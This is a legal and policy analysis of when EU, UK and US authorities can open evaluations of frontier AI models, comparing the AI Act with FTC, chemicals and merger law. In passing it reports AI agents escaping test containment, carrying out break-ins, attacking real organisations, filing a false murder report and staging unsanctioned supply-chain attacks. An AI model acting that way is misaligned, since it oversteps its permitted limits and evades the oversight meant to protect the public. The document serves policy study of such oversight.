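The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is reasonable but will be awkward to apply, because the few evaluators with experience of frontier models have often gained it by working with the developers.

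### Proceedings that can end in a fine

The Commission imposes fines through separate proceedings, which concern the developer's conduct. Under Article 5 of the procedural rules, it may open proceedings over any conduct for which the Act permits fines. Article 5 sets no standard of evidence for opening them, but it allows the Commission to use its investigative powers beforehand.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each separately restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission is therefore under little legal pressure to open proceedings quickly, since a request for information alone restarts the period.

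If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 obliges it to close the proceedings by a decision. A company cannot treat that decision as a final acquittal. The Commission can reopen proceedings by a further decision, and the rules give these examples of when it might:

- The measures that it requested from the developer do not work.
- The developer breaks commitments that the Commission had made binding.
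- The Commission closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The systemic risks that the model poses change significantly.

The last example matters for models that keep changing after release. For example, the Commission might close a case in March partly because the model could not complete a certain kind of attack. If the company gives the same model new tools and far more computing power per problem in June, and the model then succeeds half the time, the Commission could reopen the case even if everything the company told it in March was true.

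Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules provide for a decision that closes an evaluation, so a developer whose model did well might never get formal confirmation of that result.

### The August 2026 requests

The first real use of these powers came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped containment and carried out break-ins during testing that summer. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official who left open whether to follow up "more formally".

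The first formal requests for information were almost certainly sent on 24 August, though some published accounts say 26 or 29 August. Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents model developers, gives the 24 August date, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The 26 August date comes from Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, who reported that afternoon that the companies had already been sent the requests. That report rules out Mondaq's date of 29 August, which was also a Saturday. Mondaq's mistake may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* mentions one from that weekend.

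Accounts of who received them also differ. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright and transparency group alone. Virkkunen says about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. By her figures, the widely reported "more than 30" appears to be the total for both groups.

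The safety requests went to the companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. The Commission seems to have chosen them for how advanced their models were, without needing to suspect each company of wrongdoing. Virkkunen said the Commission also sent them guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. The guidance may help developers give answers good enough to make some compulsory evaluations unnecessary, and it will make gaps easier to identify where developers do not follow it.

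### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

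According to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. That judgment did not satisfy the compliance ground, which concerns information gathered under Article 91. The formal requests are made under that article, so if the replies are also insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the companies' models on that ground.

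The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. Euronews reported on 14 October that requests had gone to both companies. If these were the same requests, the panel had at most five days to contribute its questions. The Commission does not describe this contribution as a qualified alert, or as an information request backed by a third of the members. The panel can evidently influence an inquiry without using either power, but an informal contribution does not start the two-week period or oblige the AI Office to give reasons.

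KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company had received two requests, probably the August and October ones, and that the Commission got their replies on 24 November. KultureGeek is the only source for that date, but it is consistent with Bloomberg's report that a Commission spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission was assessing the replies.

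### Whether the research exemption applies

The companies' best legal argument is probably the Act's exemption for research. As adopted in 2024, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The incidents happened during tests that the companies meant to keep isolated, and an accidental break-in does not closely resemble either a planned real-world trial or ordinary laboratory research.

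The Commission could argue that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. It could also argue, wherever the model ended up, that the company failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as such a failure. KultureGeek connects this to Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks, including those linked to development. On this view, the breach would be the company's failure to foresee that its test might go wrong.

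The main question is whether the duty to deal with risks from development covers a developer's own tests. If the exemption covered everything before release, that duty would apply to less, but it would still apply to mistakes in development that can cause harm after release, such as training on corrupted data. The Commission's reading is plausible, but a developer could reasonably contest it.

The answer will depend partly on whether the model was already on sale when the company tested it, since an exemption for activity before a model goes on the market would then do little to help the company. It will also depend on effects in the EU, which is presumably why the Commission asked about them.

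Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face took place in between, in July 2026. Whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct during that year is a separate question from whether the exemption applies.

The exemption is a bigger obstacle to a fine than to an evaluation. A fine would have to be for something the companies did, and the exemption might cover their conduct during the tests. An evaluation on the systemic-risk ground concerns the risks that a model poses now. If the model is on the EU market and has systemic risk, the AI Office can test it even if the exemption covers the tests in which it escaped. If the company has never released the model, the exemption could block an evaluation too.

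### What each next step would require

No qualified alert or Article 92 evaluation had become public by 4 December 2026. The spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" suggests that it had not opened an evaluation. The statement is weaker evidence about alerts, because the panel sends those and its rules do not clearly require it to publish them.

| Next step | What it would require | State of the case on 4 December 2026 |
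|---|---|---|
| Another request for information | A stated legal basis and purpose, a list of the information wanted and a deadline | Available at any time |
| Qualified alert | 31 panel members with reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | None announced |
| Evaluation on the compliance ground | Replies that are insufficient to assess compliance, and consultation of the Board | The Commission is still assessing the replies |
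| Evaluation on the systemic-risk ground | A model with systemic risk that the Act covers, a systemic risk to investigate, and consultation of the Board | Legally possible without waiting for the replies, but none announced |
| Access decision | An evaluation to serve, stated reasons, access that suits its objectives and a deadline | None announced |
| Proceedings for a fine | Conduct for which the Act permits a fine, with no stated evidential test | Expected in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources |

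In this case, the Commission could reasonably open proceedings before testing either company's models. It would look to a company's records to find out whether the company isolated its tests properly and assessed the risk of an escape, since testing the model today would reveal little about how someone configured a network months ago. The Commission would need an evaluation to find out whether the models these companies now sell could carry out similar attacks for a customer, and how well the new safeguards would stop them.

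## How reviews begin in the United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a statute that sets out when a public body may begin testing a frontier model. A review can instead begin in three ways. A developer can agree to testing. An agency with general powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can investigate the developer. Or a standing rule can cover every model, so no case-by-case decision is needed. A standing rule can come from a law or from a company's own promise, but the developer can back out of a promise much more easily.

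| How it begins | Who decides | What they must show | Can the developer refuse? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a government institute | The institute and the developer | Nothing in law | Yes | A selection of results, if the institute publishes any |
| FTC investigation | The FTC's commissioners | That the information is relevant to something the agency may investigate | Not without risking a court order | Usually nothing before a complaint or settlement |
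| Law covering every model or developer of a certain kind | The legislature, once | That the model or developer falls within the law | No, if it wants to stay in the market | Whatever the law requires |
| Evaluators with standing access, by the developer's promise | The developer | Nothing | Yes, and it can end the arrangement later | Whatever the developer and the evaluators agree |

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

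The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its criteria for choosing which models to test in February 2024. It said that it could not test every released model and would choose by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It based these estimates on inputs such as training compute and on how accessible it expected the system to be. It intended to develop more rigorous estimates later.

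The criteria contain no threshold, so an outsider cannot use them to work out whether the institute should test a particular model. But the institute needs very little evidence to act. If the university team sent in its result of seven steps out of ten, the institute could decide the same day to test the model, without a vote or a finding of reasonable suspicion. It would then have to ask the developer for any access beyond what customers get.

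The institute (AISI) presumably doesn't need to ask for access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 it tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cyber tasks, they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

If a developer refuses to give the institute access to a closed model that is not yet on sale, the UK government has no legal power to compel it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, although it gave access to similar US organisations. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

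Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published. UK officials saw a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. Security might also have been a reason, since Mythos 5 agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of the institute's cyber tests. On 1 October the institute said it still had security work to do. Whether or not this influenced Anthropic, a developer could reasonably ask how safely a government tester handles its most dangerous model.

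Wright reports that the refusal added to the pressure to put the institute on a statutory footing. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for the same change in September. A statute could remove the option to refuse, but it would also have to specify when the institute may use its new power, and the 2024 criteria are too vague for that.

The institute publishes some of its findings but withholds proprietary and security-sensitive results, and it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Customers who already had the model by then could not have used this finding to decide whether to adopt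 it.

The best argument for testing by agreement is that developers have less to fear from it. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare models safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a company can show it an alarming result without handing evidence to the body that might fine it. The institute can also test unreleased models without first settling whether a law covers them, a question that is a problem in the EU. But the developers with the most to hide can decline. Because the institute relies on goodwill, it also has a reason to avoid annoying the companies it tests, although there is no evidence that this has changed its findings.

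### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

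NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to "major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That phrase is probably the closest the agreements come to a standard for opening a review. The early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. In May 2026 the government signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

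In June, President Trump added a separate voluntary route led by national security and Treasury officials. His Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
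2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, which is more time than outside evaluators usually get. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Its developer might still submit it to CAISI under one of the agreements.

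The administration finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though Axios' sources said "state of the art" had no clear definition. Leaving out open models is convenient for their developers but hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

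According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know details including the thresholds, the models covered and the trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

It is reasonable to keep the benchmark tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass or fail them, and attackers might learn something from them. But the government could still publish which kinds of model the framework covers and how a developer applies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer, because they know too little about the framework.

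The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would add some time, but it would help with the shortage of independent evaluators that the EU also faces.

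Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that declines review. Under the order, its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

Companies may still feel that declining a test is risky. In June, the US imposed temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ITPro. Seeing the government cut off a competitor's customers might well lead a company to volunteer for a test it would otherwise refuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could examine how the administration's treatment of Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

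By November, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Two unnamed former officials said that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could influence the centre's findings, but others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

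When a voluntary institute publishes nothing, that is a serious weakness whatever the reason, because outsiders cannot tell whether it tested a model and found little, tested it and found something alarming, or never tested it.

### The October instruction on incident reporting

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates AI policy, told companies in October 2026 (on the 10th, according to TRT Haber, the news service of Turkey's public broadcaster) that they must promptly report incidents involving their models and repair the damage. The instruction followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had, among other things, applied for visas and sent police a false murder report. The Force called reporting "not optional" and a national security duty, but according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, its statement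 included no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

TRT Haber calls the instruction binding, which is probably too strong. Six days later, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for managing incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Sharing details of AI control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies would have had good reason to mention a legal duty if the Force had created one.

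The practices define what to report. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving.

The instruction makes the US government somewhat more likely to hear about a dangerous model, but CAISI would still need the developer's agreement to examine one before release.

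### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can investigate a developer that refuses to cooperate. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public knows little about what it has asked.

The agency enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer might break it by telling customers that it tests every model for hacking ability before release when it has skipped some of those tests. Building a model that is good at hacking is not in itself deceptive, and it would be unfair only if the developer's conduct caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits of the conduct did not outweigh.

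The FTC needs very little evidence to open an investigation. The commissioners pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands for information about a subject, and one of them signs each "civil investigative demand", the FTC's version of a subpoena. The FTC Act requires only "reason to believe" that the recipient may have relevant information, so the FTC can issue a demand without suspecting the recipient of breaking the law.

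The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC demanded further reports from salt producers on how they were complying with an order to stop fixing prices. The companies argued that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC and compared it to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that the law is being violated "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The Court held that a demand is sufficient if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

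A demand for a developer's cyber test results from the past year, to check its public safety claims, would very likely meet that standard. A demand for everything the company knows about AI risk might be too indefinite. The agency needs a court order to enforce a demand, so a company can resist for a while.

The FTC starts a formal case by issuing a complaint, and "reason to believe" has a stricter meaning at this stage. The commissioners must have reason to believe that the company has broken or is breaking the law, and must think that a case would be in the public interest. They do not need to have proved the violation. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980), the Supreme Court described a complaint as "a threshold determination that further inquiry is warranted".

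The FTC's standard for issuing a complaint addresses a different question from the similar-sounding "reason to suspect" that the EU's scientific panel needs before it can send an alert. The panel considers whether a model poses a risk, and its alert can lead to an evaluation of the model. The FTC's commissioners consider whether a company broke the law, usually after the agency has gathered much of its evidence. Issuing an FTC complaint is closer to opening EU proceedings for a fine than to opening an evaluation.

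The main advantage of an FTC inquiry is that it can reach every developer, including one that turned away government testers, and obtain internal records that an outside test would not reveal. An inquiry can also lead to a settlement that requires outside checks. The FTC's 2012 settlement with Facebook required independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years, and a settlement with an AI developer could require regular model testing.

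However, a company can only hand over the results it has. If it never tested a model for a particular capability, the FTC may receive every document it requests and still not know whether the model has that capability.

The low bar also leaves room for political motives. According to Wright, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. His suspicion may be justified, and the remark does not show that the inquiry has an improper purpose. But when an agency needs so little justification to open an inquiry, outsiders have few ways to tell a safety concern from a policy dispute.

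### Testing every model by law

If a law requires a review of every model above a certain size, regulators don't have to justify each one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for introducing this in stages. Developers would notify the government before the largest training runs and share their safety test results, and independent bodies would later run their own tests. Eventually, regulators could decide whether to allow a high-risk model's release.

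Belfield would use training compute as the trigger for a review because developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after releasing it, so a regulator that waited for evidence of danger could act too late. He expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and each carries out one or two a year.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the EU threshold but reach only about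 an eighth of the bill's.

Under universal testing, a developer cannot complain that the government singled it out, and testers can find a danger that nobody suspected. They also get results for ordinary models, which makes an unusual result easier to recognise. Whether universal testing is worth the resources depends on how often testers find a problem.

A fixed compute threshold will still miss a model that achieves more with less compute. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, which has become harder since Belfield wrote. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Requiring a full evaluation for every update could quickly increase the number of tests, but exempting updates could let a developer add a dangerous capability without a full evaluation.

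Illinois' Senate Bill 315 instead provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit is easy to plan for, and nobody has to justify opening it. But if a company is audited each December and releases a model in February, the model could be on sale for ten months before the next audit. An auditor may also check only whether the company followed its own safety procedures, which can be useful but doesn't necessarily show what the model can do.

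### Evaluators with standing access

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended period, could see problems much earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to verify safety measures. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

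On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In the text quoted by Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt layers of controls and audits. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards. This wording is weaker than Sanger (2026) suggests in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, which reports that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle if something went wrong.

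The case for embedded evaluators is fairly strong because, as Sanger notes, almost all known cases of misbehaving agents were discovered only afterwards. An evaluator with access to internal systems could notice a problem during training. At that stage, an EU evaluation might face arguments about the research exemption, and an outside researcher would have no model to test. The evaluator would also know which tests the company had decided not to run.

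The objection is that the company remains in charge. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who hopes to stay has a reason to soften criticism, and one who has worked with the same engineers for a year may start to share their assumptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Wright. As rivals, they have the skill to find flaws in each other's models and little reason to hide them. But the proposed terms cover only commercially available models, tested through the interface customers use, so the companies would not test the unreleased models that embedded evaluators could examine.

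The AI Office is considering how embedded evaluation should work. Proposals in response to the November call for participants are due before an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission wants views on who should grade evaluators and whether individuals should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. It also asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records and get advance notice of new training methods, and on what grounds a developer may redact evaluators' reports.

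Another of its questions is how evaluators could widen an assessment once it is under way, and how to resolve disputes about that. Even with standing access, there must be a standard for when a review may open. An evaluator who sees a strange result still needs some basis for demanding the model's weights, and the developer will want to know what that basis is.

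## How the opening test differs from the final test

The tests in the AI Act differ in what the authority must establish and how firmly it must establish it, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong evidence. Some tests concern the risk a model poses, and others concern whether its developer broke a duty.

| Step | What the authority must show | What the test concerns |
|---|---|---|
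| Request for information | The information is necessary to assess compliance | The developer's conduct, though no suspicion is needed |
| Qualified alert | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | The model's risk |
| Evaluation on the compliance ground | The information gathered so far is insufficient | The developer's conduct |
| Evaluation on the systemic-risk ground | No stated amount of evidence | The model's risk |
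| Interim measures | Urgency due to a risk of serious damage, and a prima facie infringement | Both |
| Demand for mitigation | A serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk | The model's risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Not stated |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent infringement, or a failure to cooperate | The developer's conduct |

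### Demanding mitigation or a recall

Under the European Commission's text of Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

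The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one.

Only the demand for mitigation has its own evidential test, a "serious and substantiated concern". No court appears to have interpreted the phrase. "Substantiated" presumably means that the Commission can point to evidence. "Serious" might describe how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, or both. The Act's preamble refers to mitigation "in the case of identified systemic risks" (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 164*). This wording suggests that the Commission must have found a risk. But a recital cannot override an article, and the article requires only a concern, which is less than a finding.

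The concern also has to come from an evaluation. Even if a developer itself reports that its model can help someone make a pathogen, and nobody disputes the danger, the Commission cannot use this power until the AI Office has evaluated the model.

Read literally, Article 93 makes it harder to demand a better safety filter than to take the whole model off the market, because only the first requires a prior evaluation. This is probably a drafting accident. A recall is only "necessary" if something milder would not work, so the Commission would normally have to explain why mitigation was inadequate, and would want evidence at least as good as it needs to demand mitigation. In an emergency, though, the Commission could request a withdrawal based on the developer's documents and evaluate the model later.

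A case can also end without the Commission meeting any of these tests. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare no further grounds for action. A developer might accept a binding commitment even when the evidence against its model is weak, to avoid a longer dispute.

### Interim measures

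Interim measures require both an urgent risk and a prima facie infringement. A developer that skipped its required testing and sold a model that criminals are using against hospitals would probably meet both conditions. If the developer had done all the required testing and responded properly to the attacks, the hospitals would be in just as much danger, but the Commission could not order interim measures. It would have to request a restriction under Article 93 instead.

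The power dates from 10 August 2026, when the procedural rules entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). Two groups had tried to change it at the draft stage.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the Commission should delete the power. It said that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that are not in the Act. It also warned that measures against a model would affect many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted its use to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and a right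 to be heard.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the power as a precaution, because a model's failures can spread quickly to the companies and people that use it. Uuk wanted the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on the market and to keep it available after proceedings open. The final text contains neither side's changes.

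CCIA Europe makes a serious argument about legal authority. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and an order that keeps a product off the market goes well beyond that. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, so the interim power mainly adds speed. But the list of finable conduct in the Commission's text of Article 101 mentions measures requested under Article 93 but not interim measures. A developer that ignored an interim order could argue that the Commission had no power to fine it.

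The objection about open-source models is only partly right, because the Commission could still tell the developer to stop distributing new copies.

Uuk has the better argument on timing. The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, but an investigation may take many months and the danger may become clear halfway through. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg's sources expected, it will no longer be able to use interim measures in those cases, though it will still have Article 93.

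### Danger without a breach, and a breach without danger

Developers covered by Article 55 must assess and mitigate systemic risks and test their models using methods "reflecting the state of the art" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*), but they can do all this well and still miss something.

For example, a company tests a model in March with the best available methods and finds that it cannot give useful help with making a toxin. In September, a university group publishes a new way of prompting the model that gets it to provide that help. The model is dangerous, but the company was not negligent in March. If the company learns of the result and does nothing until December, the Commission could argue that it negligently failed to mitigate a known risk. If the Commission has evaluated the model and requested a specific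 safeguard, its case is simpler, because it only has to show that the company intentionally or negligently failed to comply.

If the Commission ever fines developers over dangerous models, most of the fines would probably be for refusing to deal with a danger after the Commission had learned of it and asked them to. The Commission would rarely need to prove that a developer should have known of the danger from the start.

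It is easier to imagine a developer breaching its duties with a model that poses no danger. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists duties that include writing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, adopting a copyright policy and appointing a representative in the EU. A developer outside Europe could fail to appoint a representative even if its model only translates recipes.

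The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure, even if the model poses no risk. Without these fines, a developer with a dangerous model would do best to keep the evaluators out. The Commission must still consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted when it sets the fine.

### US chemicals law and the meaning of "may present"

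US chemicals law is easier to follow because both its tests have the same object. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order companies to test a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It can restrict the chemical if it finds that it "presents" one. (The law said "presents or will present" until Congress amended it in 2016.)

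In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit had to decide how much "may" requires. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid used to make metal soaps and other industrial products. Studies suggested that it damaged the livers of laboratory animals and caused malformations in their offspring, and similar chemicals had caused cancer in animals. No product on sale contained it, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year, and the EPA thought it might get on their skin.

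The manufacturers replied that the workers wore gloves. They paid for a survey of glove use and submitted an Eastman Kodak study of whether the acid could get through the gloves. They also argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not, and that the agency needed direct evidence that the acid had touched someone.

The court rejected both arguments. The EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that the chemical was toxic enough, and that people were exposed to enough of it, to create an unreasonable risk. The agency could infer exposure from how companies made and used the acid. It had to rebut the evidence about gloves only if that evidence reduced exposure to a theoretical possibility. Even rare or one-off contact could be enough if there was a real basis for thinking a single dose might be harmful.

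The argument applies quite well to AI. Toxicity is like what a model can do, exposure is like how many people can get it to do that, and a developer's safeguards are like the gloves. Under the court's reasoning, a developer could not block an evaluation just by showing that its filters usually work. It would have to show that the chance of anyone getting past them was merely theoretical, and no developer of a popular model is likely to be able to show that.

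The court also treated a gap in the data as a separate condition, so the EPA had to show that the chemical "may present" a risk, that existing data were insufficient, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. The AI Act never requires both a suspected risk and insufficient information. One ground for an evaluation requires insufficient information, and the other gives suspicion of a risk as an example of when it applies.

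An easy opening test is of limited use if the regulator cannot act on what it learns, and the EPA found it much harder to restrict a chemical than to order tests. In 1991 another appeals court struck down the agency's ban on most asbestos products, partly because the agency had failed to consider alternatives, according to the coverage that Nakayama (1992) cites. Rothschild (2024) reports that some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the requirement to justify the ban with a cost-benefit analysis, and that removing this analysis from decisions about unreasonable risk became the Democrats' top priority in the 2016 negotiations.

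The comparison with AI models fails because of how long the process took. A government committee recommended 2-ethylhexanoic acid for testing in May 1984, the EPA issued its final rule in November 1986, the companies submitted their last results in June 1988, and the court ruled that October. The results still applied because the substance had not changed, but several generations of AI models would appear in that time. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, which a chemical cannot do. And a thief can copy a model's weights almost for free, whereas more of a chemical has to be manufactured.

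The court upheld the EPA's reading of "may" partly because courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so Congress would be wise to define "may" in any similar law for AI.

### Mergers and the move from doubt to probability

Merger control also has two stages. A competition authority first reviews a proposed merger fairly quickly, then opens an in-depth inquiry if it sees a possible problem. At both stages the authority predicts how the merger would affect competition, and neither stage requires the companies to have done anything wrong.

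The leading UK case on the first stage concerned a merger between iSoft and Torex, which both sold software to the healthcare market. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority for first-stage reviews, decided not to refer the merger for an in-depth inquiry. IBA Health, a company that had complained about the merger, challenged that decision. The law required a reference where the Office believed that it "may be the case" that a merger would substantially lessen competition, and the Court of Appeal (2004) had to interpret those words.

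IFLR's *After IBA* explains that, under the judgment, "may" covers a likelihood below 50% as long as it is more than fanciful. The Office rewrote its guidance that October to say it would refer a merger if it had a reasonable belief, objectively justified by the facts, that there was a "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition. The in-depth inquiry then decides whether the harm is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities).

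EU merger control follows a similar pattern. Under the Merger Regulation, the Commission must open an in-depth inquiry if a merger raises "serious doubts" about its compatibility with the single market. The standard of proof for the final decision was disputed until the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *CK Telecoms*, which concerned the Commission's decision to block a merger of the mobile operators Three and O2 in the UK. A lower court had required a "strong probability" of harm. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had to show only that harm was more likely than not, even though the analysis was a complicated forecast.

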